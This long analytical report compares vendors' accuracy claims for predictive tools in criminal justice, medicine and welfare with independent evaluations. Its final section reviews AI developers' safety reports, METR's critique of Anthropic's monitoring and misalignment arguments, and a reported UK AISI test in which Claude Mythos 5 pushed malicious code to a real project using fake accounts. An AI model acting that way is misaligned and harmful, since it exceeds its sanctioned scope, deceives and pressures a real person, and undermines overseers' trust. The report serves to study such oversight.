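The estimate is shaky, partly because there are only 12 designers' samples. The designers' and independent samples also cover different mixes of tools, so some of the gap may be a difference between tools. About a third of the 92 independent samples tested either the LSI-R or a psychopathy checklist meant to measure personality, not risk, and neither tool had any designers' samples. Three of the designers' samples tested a domestic violence checklist that appears only once among the independent samples. There was too little data to compare designers and outsiders one tool at a time.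 The result also depends on the threshold. It holds when "moderate" and "high" ratings both count as flags, but when only "high" counts, the difference could easily be due to chance.

An earlier study, *Is There an Allegiance Effect for Assessment Instruments?* (Blair, Marcus and Boccaccini, 2008), covered only three tools, so the mixing of different tools is less of a problem. It found an average correlation between score and reoffending of 0.37 in studies by the tools' authors and 0.28 in independent ones. The difference remained when each tool's original validation was left out.

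Harris, Rice and Quinsey, who had helped design two of those three tools, disagreed. Blair and colleagues had used only published studies, some of which shared subjects. When Harris, Rice and Quinsey added unpublished studies of their own two tools and removed the overlaps, designers and outsiders got similar AUCs, though Harris and colleagues didn't report a statistical test of the difference. A master's thesis by Guy, supervised by designers of other well-known tools, also found no effect. The two analyses that found an authorship effect came from people who hadn't designed the tools in question, and the two that found none came from designers or a designer's student, but this doesn't settle who is right.

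Even if the effect is real, it may have an innocent explanation. Designers know their tool well, train the people who fill it in, and tend to use it on the kind of offender it was made for. Lilienfeld and Jones (2008), in *Allegiance Effects in Assessment*, suggest the neutral name "investigator effect" for this reason. They also list less flattering possibilities, most of which can happen in good faith: designers may leave disappointing studies unpublished, report only the outcomes that worked, or recheck their data only when the results look bad.

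Lilienfeld and Jones propose a way to separate these explanations. If designers do better because they are more skilled at using the tool, their advantage should be largest for tools that rely heavily on the user's judgment. If it isn't, the advantage probably arises when they analyse and report the data. In the 2013 figures, the designers' odds ratio was 2.1 times the independent one for tools with a fixed formula and 1.7 times for tools that rely on judgment, which points weakly towards analysis and reporting. Singh, Grann and Fazel draw the opposite conclusion, arguing that fixed formulas suffer most when users depart from the instructions. But neither difference was statistically significant on its own, and their data on rater training and agreement between raters didn't account for the effect.

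The reason for the gap may not matter much to a buyer. A probation office won't have the designer on hand to train its staff, so the independent figure is the better forecast even if the designer's figure is honest. But the buyer does need to know whether a figure came from the designer or from an independent study. In 25 of the 83 studies, an author had designed the tool or translated it into another language, and none of the 25 declared this as a conflict of interest. Six of the 16 journals involved had asked authors to declare such conflicts.

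### Tools that courts use at sentencing

Nine years later, in *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing*, Fazel, Burghart and colleagues (2022) reviewed 36 studies of 11 tools that courts use to inform sentences. The studies covered 597,665 people. In the 16 independent tests with more than 500 people, AUCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.75. The LSI-R, which had the most independent tests of this size, averaged 0.64. AUCs were typically higher in small studies and in studies that involved the tools' developers.

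Seven of the 11 tools had at least one independent validation, and two had no eligible validation of any kind. For the other two, Ohio's ORAS and the British OASys, only the developers had published tests. Those tests together included about 305,000 people, more than half of all participants in the review.

Only two of the 36 studies reported calibration, both for the Static-99, a tool for men convicted of sexual offences. In one study it predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as there were, and in the other 1.3 times, though the second figure is imprecise enough to be consistent with no overprediction. For nearly all these tools, a judge therefore can't tell from the published evidence whether the stated risks are right. Calibration is also rarely reported in forensic psychiatry. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues,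 2023) reviewed 50 studies of patients leaving secure hospitals, and only one study reported it. The pooled independent AUCs for violent reoffending ranged from 0.64 to 0.72.

Both reviews have weaknesses. Fazel and colleagues rated 14 of the 16 large independent tests as having a high risk of bias, often because the researchers had data only on crimes recorded in one American state. But they used a rating scale designed for medicine and concede that it may be too strict for research on crime. They also give OxRec, a tool with an AUC of 0.76, as an example of better quality. For that figure they cite a study by Fazel, who helped develop OxRec.

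The review shows that a typical sentencing tool ranks people moderately well and that the evidence for it is thin. It doesn't show that most vendors exaggerate. An AUC of 0.64 contradicts a vendor's claim only if the vendor claimed better performance, and the review didn't compare each result with the vendor's claims.

### What happens to medical models in a new hospital

Medicine allows a more direct comparison because researchers usually report an AUC when they publish a prediction model, and others can then test the same model elsewhere. The largest collection of such tests covers heart disease and stroke. For *External Validations of Cardiovascular Clinical Prediction Models*, Wessler, Nelson and colleagues (2021) searched for every external validation of 1,382 published models and found none for 58% of them.

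Where there was a test, the model usually did worse than it had at the start. The median AUC was 0.77 in the original data and 0.73 in the new data, and about four in five tests came out below the original figure. Wessler and colleagues express the loss as a share of the model's advantage over guessing:

change = (new AUC − original AUC) ÷ (original AUC − 0.5)

A fall from 0.77 to 0.73 is a loss of 15% by this measure. The median loss across all the tests was 11%, and it depended heavily on how much the new patients resembled the old ones:

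| New patients compared with the original ones | Median AUC | Median change |
|---|---|---|
| Closely related | 0.78 | −3.7% |
| Related | 0.75 | −9.0% |
| Distantly related | 0.70 | −17.2% |

Models also did 9.8 percentage points better on this scale when their developers reported the external test in the same article as the model than when people with no connection to the developers ran the test. For a model with an original AUC of 0.77, that is a difference of about 0.03. This authorship effect is much smaller than the one for violence tools, and it comes from a far larger set of tests. After Wessler and colleagues adjusted for other differences between the studies, it was about as large as the drop in performance between closely related and distantly related patients. Developers may choose test hospitals that resemble their own in ways that a three-way classification misses.

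A single independent test can also be misleading. *Empirical Evidence That There Is No Such Thing As A Validated Prediction Model* (van Leeuwen, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2024) used the same collection to measure how much a model's AUC varies from one place to another. The standard deviation was typically about 0.055, after allowing for chance variation within each study. With that much variation, the AUC in the next hospital could be 0.1 higher or lower than the model's average, however many hospitals have already tested it.

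A model's first external validation can be misleading. CRUSADE, a model for heart patients, had an AUC of 0.82 in its first validation (95% range 0.77 to 0.87). After eight more validations, its average AUC was 0.69, and the plausible range for the next hospital was 0.50 (no better than chance) to 0.89 (very good).

This variation lets us roughly estimate the bias in famous cases. If 100 models all performed exactly as their developers promised on average across many places, and someone tested each in one new place, the six worst results would fall short by about 0.1 on average, given a standard deviation of 0.055. An article about those six would be accurate and convincing, but it would mislead readers about the other 94.

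The largest shortfall that outsiders found for COMPAS was 0.04, about the ordinary drop for a heart-disease model. But the first version of Epic's sepsis alert fell below Epic's range at all nine hospitals in one network as well as in Michigan, so an unlucky choice of hospital can't explain its shortfall.

Performance doesn't always drop in outside tests. *Does poor methodological quality of prediction modeling studies translate to poor model performance?* compares models for patients with brain injuries by how soundly they were built. The well-made models had a median AUC of 0.78 in development and 0.80 in outside tests, while the median for the poorly made ones fell from 0.86 to 0.79. The developers' figures favored the poorly made models, but the two groups performed about equally well in outside tests.

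Newer methods still need testing. According to *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit Sepsis*, a 2026 review, 27 of 75 studies of such models reported external validation. Only three had any evidence from following patients forward in time.

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a risk score since August 2016 to help staff decide which calls about neglected children to investigate. A university team led by Rhema Vaithianathan and including Emily Putnam-Hornstein built the tool, according to the county's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. The county commissioned outside evaluators while it was still introducing the tool.

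Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, describe how it works. The software combines a family's records from child protection, the courts, the jail and other county services. For each child in the home, it estimates the chance that a court will remove the child within two years if the county investigates. The call screener sees only the highest score, on a scale from 1 to 20. If that score is above 17 and there is a child aged 16 or under, the screener sees a "High Risk Protocol" notice instead of the score. The call then goes to investigation unless a supervisor overrides it. The investigators never see the score, so it can't directly influence their decisions.

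Allegheny County wanted its Family Screening Tool to make screeners' decisions more accurate and more consistent. It hired researchers at Stanford University to test whether the tool did so, under a competitive contract, according to the county's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). The evaluators were therefore independent of the tool's builders, though the county paid them and supplied the records. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) compared about 31,000 children from before the tool was introduced with about 34,000 from afterward in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County's Child Welfare Office*.

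They counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the investigator took further action or someone reported the child again within 60 days. By that standard, accuracy rose, but some of the gain faded over time, and it faded faster for black children than for white children. Decisions not to investigate may have become slightly less accurate. Consistency between screeners didn't detectably change, though only 11 screeners had handled enough calls in both periods to be compared. The county published these mixed results, which showed part of the improvement in accuracy it had hoped for and no clear improvement in consistency.

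The Stanford researchers later evaluated a second version of the model, which the county adopted in November 2018. Under this version, the average score of investigated children rose, but the chance that the county then accepted a child for services fell by 8 percentage points, according to Allegheny County's summary of the findings, *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023). Some of the fall probably had other causes, since acceptance also declined after reports of abuse, which the county must investigate whatever the score. Children were less likely to be reported or investigated again in the next 180 days. The summary also reports that differences in outcomes between black and white children shrank.

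The most favourable evidence is about race and comes from the 2026 paper, two of whose three authors built the tool. Before the county introduced it, screeners were 11 percentage points more likely to send a call for investigation if it involved a black child. Afterwards, this gap was 3.3 points smaller, and among calls with the same score it fell by about half. The gap in how often children were removed from home within three months also fell by about half. For removals, Rittenhouse and colleagues could use the reports of abuse as a comparison group, which helps to rule out general trends in the county.

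The two teams disagree on some points. Rittenhouse and colleagues write that, as far as they know, the timing of the launch was unrelated to other changes in how the county handled calls. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince list several changes that accompanied the tool. For example, staff had previously visited any reported family with a child under seven before deciding whether to investigate, and the county lowered the age limit to four. Rittenhouse and colleagues also found that screeners varied less in how they treated black and white families, while Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found no clear change in consistency. The Rittenhouse study covers a longer period and measures consistency differently, so both results could be right. But the authorship effect is a reason to give the less flattering evaluation more weight.

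A deeper objection concerns the outcome label. The county's website describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience "harm", but the model predicts removal, which is a decision by the authorities. If courts and caseworkers are too quick to take children from certain families, the model will learn to predict those removals, and an evaluation that counts removals or further action as successful predictions won't reveal the problem. The inputs have a similar weakness, because families who have never needed public services leave fewer records to score.

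Allegheny did not assign calls to the tool at random, so the tool's effect there is less certain than the benefits that the two trials of similar tools found elsewhere. Still, the claim that it modestly improved some of the screeners' decisions held up when outsiders tested it, and most risk scores have not passed such a test.

### Predicting who will be shot in Chicago

In *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It*, Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues (2022) worked on the problem that Chicago's Strategic Subject List had failed to solve. They used police records on almost 644,000 people to predict who would be shot in the next 18 months, then checked the predictions against records that had not been used to train the model.

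Of the 500 people with the highest predicted risk, about 13% (about 65 people) were shot within 18 months, roughly 130 times the rate for the average Chicagoan. The ratio would be smaller in a comparison with other people with police records, but 13% is still a very high risk in absolute terms.

The outcome label was better than in most of the earlier cases because being shot, unlike being arrested, doesn't depend on whom the police choose to pursue. The researchers could therefore check whether biased police records had inflated the predictions for black men, and found that on average they had not. The mix of people predicted to be shot closely matched the mix of people who were shot.

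However, the model can't score people with no police record, and a short list misses most victims even when it is accurate. At a rate of 0.1%, a city of about 2.7 million people would have some 2,700 shooting victims over 18 months. The top 500 would include about one in forty of them, and 87% of the people on the list would not be shot. Heller and colleagues recommend using the predictions for social services and warn of legal and ethical barriers to using them for law enforcement.

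The model's developers had no product to sell, but they tested their own model on records from the same city that supplied the training data. By the standard that applies to vendors, this is a careful internal validation, and it does not show how well the model would perform in another city or when used by other people.

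## Why the claims and the evaluations diverged

Many of the claims that outsiders checked in the six cases either gave an accurate figure for something that mattered little to the buyer or had never been tested. Few were plainly false.

### False, beside the point or untested

Michigan made the clearest false claim. The state's unemployment agency said that its software detected fraud, then reversed most of the findings the software had made alone. In its register entry, Amsterdam still rates its welfare model above its own staff, a claim the evidence has contradicted since the 2023 pilot. Some false statements were about who used a system rather than how accurate it was. Police staff, some of them senior, told the Chicago Office of Inspector General that no outside agency could see the department's risk scores, but the department had agreed in July 2015 to share them with the county sheriff.

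More often, the claims were true but irrelevant. Chicago's list included most of the city's shooting victims, but it had nearly 400,000 names. PredPol chose better boxes than the Los Angeles crime analysts, who did no better than a count of the past week's crimes. Epic's AUC was accurate for sepsis as recorded in hospital billing, and DWP's hit rate was accurate for a pilot in 16 councils. COMPAS ranks people about as well as its developers reported, but that doesn't show that it improves on a judge.

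Northpointe never tested COMPAS against judges before telling users that statistics beat human judgment. No published comparison with a plain map of the same data supported PredPol's slogan, "More Than a Hotspot Tool". The Chicago police said that version 5 of their model was over three times as accurate as version 1, but no outsider checked this. An untested claim may still be true, and the Chicago one is plausible.

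How to classify a claim can depend on how the buyer reads it. Epic's range of 0.76 to 0.83 accurately describes three sites, but it is false if read as a forecast for hospitals in general. A hospital deciding whether to turn on the alert will probably read it that way, because it needs a forecast.

### The causes compared

In the table, "main" marks a cause that explains much of the gap. "Some" marks a cause that played a smaller part or affected only some of the claims, and a dash means there is no good evidence for that cause. The last column covers both the British and Dutch welfare scores.

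| Cause | Chicago list | COMPAS | PredPol | Epic, version 1 | Michigan | Welfare scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome label differs from the thing of interest | Some | Some | Some | Main | Main | Main |
| Leakage | Some | – | – | Main | – | – |
| Changed population or setting | Some | Some | Some | Main | – | Main |
| Flattering measure or denominator | Main | Some | Main | Some | Main | Some |
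| No comparison with existing practice | Main | Main | Main | Main | Some | Some |
| No useful action attached | Main | – | Some | Some | – | Some |
| Evaluation by interested parties | Main | Some | Main | Main | Main | Main |
| Versions replaced before anyone tested them | Main | – | – | Some | – | Some |
| Secret model, data or contract | Main | Some | Main | Main | Some | Some |
| Faulty records | Some | – | – | – | Main | – |

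COMPAS shows that secrecy and self-interest don't by themselves make an accuracy figure wrong. Its vendor kept the weights secret and its developers ran the main published test, yet their figure held up. They had reported a modest number for much the same outcome that outsiders later used, and had tested the tool on the kind of people it would go on to score. Epic and Michigan went wrong on exactly those points. Secrecy was harmful because it delayed the discovery of mistakes. Hospitals used Epic's alert for about three years before the Michigan researchers published their test.

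### Measuring the wrong thing

A mismatch between the outcome label and what the system is meant to predict affects every case, and it is the hardest problem for a vendor to notice. A model trained on billing codes, as Epic's was, will look good when the vendor tests it against billing codes. A larger sample won't reveal the mismatch, because it will have the same label.

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) gives a well-known example from outside the six cases. ImpactPro, a product that picks patients for extra medical help, predicts healthcare costs as a stand-in for healthcare needs. People with poor access to care have lower costs than equally sick people with good access, so the product underestimates their needs. Social scientists have long studied validity, or whether a measurement captures what it is supposed to. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating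 the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) turns that work into questions for an agency to discuss before it builds a model.

Using a tool on a different population can do as much harm as building it on a bad label. Wang and colleagues cite research on the Public Safety Assessment, the hand-scored pretrial tool, which found that violent reoffending in some places that use it is less than a tenth as common as in the cases used to build it. A grade that meant a 10% risk in the original data might mean about 1% in those places, but a judge would see the same grade.

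Leakage was a main cause only in Epic's case, though it is very common in research. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) describe eight types of leakage and list 17 fields in which reviewers had found it, affecting 329 papers. The version published in 2023 counts 294 papers. By May 2024, the project's running list included 648 papers in 30 fields. These counts cover only known errors, so they don't show what share of all papers leakage affects.

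Kapoor and Narayanan also re-ran studies that predicted civil wars. Several had reported that complex machine-learning models greatly outperformed logistic regression, the simple method behind Epic's first model. In every one of these, the advantage came from leakage, and once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected it, the complex models did not perform meaningfully better. Nobody could have found the errors by reading the papers, and a hospital manager with a vendor's two-page summary has even less information.

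According to Kamran and colleagues, American quality measures made leakage worse for sepsis alerts. The measures reward hospitals for treating suspected sepsis early, so doctors often order treatment before a patient meets the formal criteria.

The blog post *What is a claim in ML-oriented research* (2021), an early response to Kapoor and Narayanan's work, highlights another weakness they had identified, that papers give too little information about how uncertain their results are. The vendors' figures share this weakness. For example, PredPol's claim to have cut crime "2.1X" as much as police analysts had no margin of error.

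### Large improvements on very little

A small gain over a low baseline can look impressive as a percentage. Saunders and colleagues imagine a method that correctly identifies one future killer among 100,000 people, and a new one that identifies six. That is a 500% improvement, but even if the police's prevention programme always worked, they would have to run it for all 100,000 people to prevent six murders.

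Comparing the tool with existing practice would show that many such figures were misleading, but vendors seldom published that comparison. The simpler alternatives were a list of everyone with a criminal record, a map of last year's crimes, a defendant's age and number of convictions, and a doctor's suspicion. Each did about as well as the product, or might have. An agency could have tried most of them in a few days with records it already had.

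### Predictions without a plan

Chicago's first list is the clearest case of a prediction that came with no useful action. John Hollywood, one of the RAND evaluators, told Fortune (2016) that the programme "just got lost" among the department's many other anti-crime efforts until police needed suspects. He also told ABC7 Chicago that "no one should be surprised" when little happens if you only hand out a list of people at high risk. The score didn't distinguish people likely to commit violence from people likely to be victims of it, and the two groups need different kinds of help.

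Researchers disagree about how often a good prediction is enough to guide a policy decision. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues argue that many policy problems resemble deciding whether to take an umbrella. Carrying one doesn't change the weather, so you only need to know whether it will rain. Wang and colleagues reply that they have found no real policy problem of this kind. A decision about a person usually changes what happens to that person, so the agency also needs to know which action would help. High bail, for example, may make a defendant more likely to reoffend.

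The cases mostly support Wang and colleagues on this point. A police commander can know who is likely to be shot without knowing what to do about it. Choosing which benefit claims to review comes closer to needing only a prediction, because a review can't change whether last month's payment was correct. But even there, the British score flagged changes that councils would have heard about anyway.

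### Do such systems work at all?

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Raji, Kumar and colleagues argue that the trouble starts with an assumption that AI products work. They sorted 283 reported failures into four groups: impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after launch, and failures of communication, such as overstated capabilities. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reprints this classification and warns that misleading advertising could become a substantial source of risk.

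"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" argues that critics, like vendors, tend to assume a tool works, even when they dispute whether it is fair or how to explain its decisions. The COMPAS dispute fits this pattern. Journalists, academics and the vendor argued from 2016 over whether the tool was racially biased, but Dressel and Farid's comparison of its accuracy with that of untrained people didn't appear until 2018.

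Raji and colleagues go too far in calling many predictive policing tools "practically impossible" on the grounds that accurate data on when and where crimes occur will never exist. That is a serious problem for burglary or drug offences, which often go unreported. It matters much less for shootings, and Heller and colleagues later predicted shooting victims in Chicago fairly well. The 283 cases Raji and colleagues studied came from a database of incidents and controversies, so they can't show how often AI products fail.

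Wang and colleagues argue more broadly against "predictive optimization", which they define as using machine learning to predict a person's future and then making a decision about that person on that basis. They list seven flaws, among them poor labels, changed populations, limits to what anyone can predict, and the lack of a real way to appeal. They found at least partial evidence of all seven in each of eight systems, including COMPAS and Allegheny County's child-protection score. In their 2023 draft, they conclude that such systems are "presumptively illegitimate" and that developers should have to show that a tool does no harm. In the abstract of the 2024 version, they write instead that the concerns cause predictive optimization "to fail on its own terms".

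This argument faces several good objections. Two of the six cases fall outside the definition, since PredPol scored places and Michigan's software followed rules that officials had written. Both failed for many of the same reasons as the others, so the causes aren't specific to machine learning about individuals. Some of the weakness of Epic's first model, which Wang and colleagues use to illustrate the limits of prediction, came from bad engineering, since the second version did much better on the same patients. A tool's flaws also don't establish that it is worse than the alternative. The outside evaluation in Allegheny found modest benefits despite the flaws, as did two randomised trials of similar child-protection scores elsewhere.

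Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang ask what that alternative is. Without a model, agencies fall back on crude categories such as "veteran" or "below the poverty line", which hardly anyone tests. Wang and colleagues accept much of this but answer that officials could test their rules if they chose to. They add that a simple formula, worked out by hand, often predicts about as well as machine learning.

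The most recent work, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025), is less sweeping and treats the mixed record as a problem of design and testing. Its co-authors include Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan. The paper cites a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, where a system that used student data to guide advisers raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. It also cites a study that found little or no effect from Wisconsin's early-warning score for school dropouts, and a trial in which caseworkers mostly ignored a tool's recommendations of job programmes for unemployed people. Liu and colleagues want evaluators to test the whole process of prediction, decision and outcome. They also warn that buyers can't rely on vendors' figures to forecast their own results, because vendors usually develop a model for different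 people or a different task.

### Exaggeration or honest error

The best evidence of deliberate exaggeration concerns PredPol. Jeffrey Brantingham, whose slides advertised the "2.1X" figure, had co-written the report on the trial that produced it, so he was in a position to know how little the ratio meant.

Raji and colleagues describe similar behaviour at Amazon. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union ran Amazon's face-recognition product on members of Congress, and it wrongly matched 28 of them to police mugshots. Amazon replied that police should set the confidence threshold at 95% or 99%, though its promotional material had used 80% or 85%.

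There is also good evidence that some of the errors were honest. Data leakage also occurs in the work of academics who have nothing to sell. Epic's use of billing codes was convenient but a poor choice. The company dropped them in version 2, whose reported accuracy has held up in four health systems. DWP gained nothing by giving councils a hit rate that the councils' own reviews would soon contradict.

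Still, honest mistakes should sometimes make a product look worse than it is, and the errors in these cases nearly always made it look better. This is partly because the cases became known when the products fell short of the vendors' claims. Lilienfeld and Jones also warn that designers may recheck only disappointing results, which would push the published figures in the vendor's favour.

Vendors and deployers also tended to answer criticism by defending a different claim, so their replies may be true without addressing the criticism. The Chicago police and equivant both defended the accuracy of their models when the criticism was about something else. In Epic's case, the criticism was about accuracy. The leakage study had found that its model ranked patients poorly before treatment, and a spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*) that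 other organisations had reported benefits for patients.

A regulator may not need to prove that the vendor meant to deceive anyone. Raji and colleagues note that the US Federal Trade Commission can act against misleading claims about consumer products without proving intent.

### Why buyers rarely asked for proof

Testing a product often costs more than the buyer thinks it is worth. A proper study of PredPol would probably have cost Plainfield more than a year's use of the software, and Los Angeles was getting it free. Federal grants paid for Chicago's model, and according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General, an extension of the 2015 grant set money aside for the "necessary quantitative evaluation" of versions 5 and 6. But the full evaluation never happened, so a lack of money isn't the whole explanation.

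The tool's mistakes also seldom do the buyer much harm. A false fraud finding in Michigan cost the claimant thousands of dollars and brought the agency penalty income. A wrongly flagged Housing Benefit claim cost a British council about £22, while the claimant had to produce paperwork and risked losing the benefit. Hospitals are a partial exception, because their staff have to respond to false alarms. Even so, Wong and colleagues cite research showing that health systems commonly adopt such tools without testing them locally.

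Many buyers couldn't have judged the evidence. Raji and colleagues describe how the testing company ETS used voice recognition to look for people who had sent someone else to take their English exam for a British visa. ETS classed 58% of 58,459 tests as "invalid" and 39% as "questionable", leaving only 3% unflagged. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, had no staff who could check this result and did not at that stage ask an outside expert, but it began cancelling visas. About 12,500 people later appealed against immigration decisions, and 3,600 won, few of them by disproving the accusation.

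Officials also have political reasons to use an algorithm. It lets them present a contested choice as a technical one, which Wang and colleagues consider a large part of its appeal. It also shows that they are doing something. When ABC7 Chicago covered the RAND findings, a city alderman answered, "It does work", and reasoned that taking one person off the street probably removes a lot of guns. An official who already believes this has little reason to pay for a study whose results might contradict it.

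### Where the evaluators fell short

Some of the vendors' complaints were fair, including that evaluations tested outdated versions. RAND's study of Chicago's list and Kamran and colleagues' paper on Epic's alert both appeared when newer versions of those systems were already in use. This complaint is weaker for Epic, because many hospitals still had the old model.

Small counts were a bigger problem. RAND's comparison depended on three murders among 426 listed people, a rate of 0.7%. Suppose the programme had cut the risk of murder by half. The usual formula for the number of people a study needs in each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates p₁ and p₂, is:

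people per group ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

With rates of 0.7% and 0.35%, this gives about 6,700 people. No study of the 426 could have shown whether the list was saving lives unless the effect was very large. Saunders and colleagues describe a field experiment by Hunt and colleagues in which police patrolled blocks that a model had identified as high-risk. Property crime didn't fall compared with ordinary hotspot policing, but this experiment may also have been too small to detect a drop, and some districts didn't carry out the programme as planned.

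Evaluators also disagree about what they are measuring. *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance* applied three slightly different interpretations of one sepsis definition to the same intensive-care records. Depending on the interpretation, the number of admissions with sepsis ranged from 867 to 2,178, and the AUC shifted by up to 6%, about as much as it did between the worst model and the best. Epic's shortfall in Michigan was larger, but Epic and the Michigan evaluators used different definitions altogether.

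Even the careful 2026 study of Epic's second version has a problem of this kind, because the model was already sending alerts during the test. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders help classify the patient as a sepsis case. The alert can then help create the outcome that makes it look correct, much as Chicago detectives who looked for suspects on the list made the list look better. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this and found no rise in recorded sepsis after the launch, which suggests that the effect was small. They couldn't test both versions silently because the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care. They got Epic's own accuracy figures from a video call with two people from the company.

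Both the vendors and the independent evaluators made weak comparisons. The Markup didn't compare PredPol with a simple map, and Dressel and Farid didn't compare COMPAS with judges. The evaluators had to work with whatever records they could get. The vendors and agencies could have run better comparisons at any time, since they had the software, the records and the staff whose judgment the software was supposed to improve.

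## What outsiders found when they checked AI developers' safety claims

The companies that build large AI models also publish claims about risk, and outsiders have begun to check them. These claims are harder to check than those in the six cases. A researcher can count how many flagged patients developed sepsis, but an AI developer typically claims that its model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and there are no past catastrophes to count. Developers instead rely on safety evaluations, which test whether a model can or would cause serious harm, or whether its safeguards work. In the most thorough outside reviews so far, reviewers mostly agreed that the risk was low but found the developer's argument for it weak. A British government test also found behavior that the developer's own tests had not predicted.

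### What developers publish

Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe the tests they ran. The card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is 244 pages long. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic called the model its "best-aligned model" to date, meaning the one that most reliably behaved as intended. Anthropic also thought the model probably posed a greater alignment-related risk than any it had released. Both can be true because a more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves.

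A safety framework is a company's policy on which dangers to test for and what to do if a model turns out to be dangerous. A risk report collects the evidence and argues for an overall conclusion. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of a catastrophe caused by the company's models acting on their own was very low but not fully negligible.

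Developers pay for these documents and their employees write them, so they are vendor evaluations. Anthropic has added some outside checks. It published the 2025 pilot report with reviews by its own staff and by METR, a donation-funded non-profit research group that tests AI models. Its August 2026 report also includes a review by Claude, but Claude is Anthropic's own model, so that review is hardly independent.

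### METR's review of the August 2026 report

In that report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. Misalignment means a model acts in ways its developer did not intend. The previous rating was "very low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the new rating with eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have the strong covert capabilities they would need to do harm unnoticed. Another is that severe misalignment is very unlikely to affect a model's behaviour everywhere without anyone knowing. A third is that monitoring and other safeguards would probably stop milder misalignment from leading to a catastrophe.

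Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), examined this argument in October. Their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* was based only on the company's internal version of the report, which contained material missing from the public one. They call the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions after hearing its comments.

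METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

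The reason for a low rating matters because capabilities are rising. Take two imaginary arguments that put the risk at the same level:

| | Argument based on alignment | Argument based on limited capability |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model is badly misaligned | 2% | 50% |
| Chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe | 50% | 2% |
| Chance that the safeguards then fail | 25% | 25% |
| Overall risk | 0.25% | 0.25% |
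| Overall risk if the next model is certainly capable enough | 0.5% | 12.5% |

The numbers are invented, and Anthropic's real argument combined all three elements. But if METR is right about which element the argument depended on most, we can infer little from the August rating about models released a year later.

Showing that a model's capabilities are limited is also getting harder. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5, one of the models covered by the report, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5 could fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because of information from Anthropic.

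Anthropic had conceded some of METR's points in advance. In the limitations section of its report, it acknowledges that models may have stronger covert capabilities and recognise tests more often than it believes, and may have forms of misalignment that are harder to find than it expects. It also offered better access for future reviews, announcing on October 15, five days before METR's review came out, that six METR staff were getting nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessors. Akinai (2026) reports on the Japanese site Nihon Jiji Shimbun that Anthropic would have no veto over publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

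METR has also reviewed Anthropic's claims about the risk that AI might take over so much research and development that progress speeds up dangerously. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* covers the February report, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the August one.

| Anthropic's report | Anthropic's conclusion | METR's verdict |
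|---|---|---|
| February 2026, automated research | Risk very low | The report does not adequately support this |
| August 2026, misalignment | Risk low | Probably right, mainly because capabilities were limited |
| August 2026, automated research | Risk low | Right, but the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold |

In the first row, METR objected to the argument but did not find that the risk was high. The last row is more awkward for Anthropic, because METR thought it plausible that the models had crossed an early warning threshold without Anthropic concluding that they had. A company sets such a threshold to notice a danger before it becomes serious.

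### A test that reached a real person

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models for dangerous abilities. In July 2026 it was running exercises in which models had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. To see the full extent of the models' abilities, it had left the internet connected and switched off the filters that normally block hacking.

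In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the exercise and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer never accepted the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) gives the totals for seven models:

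| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

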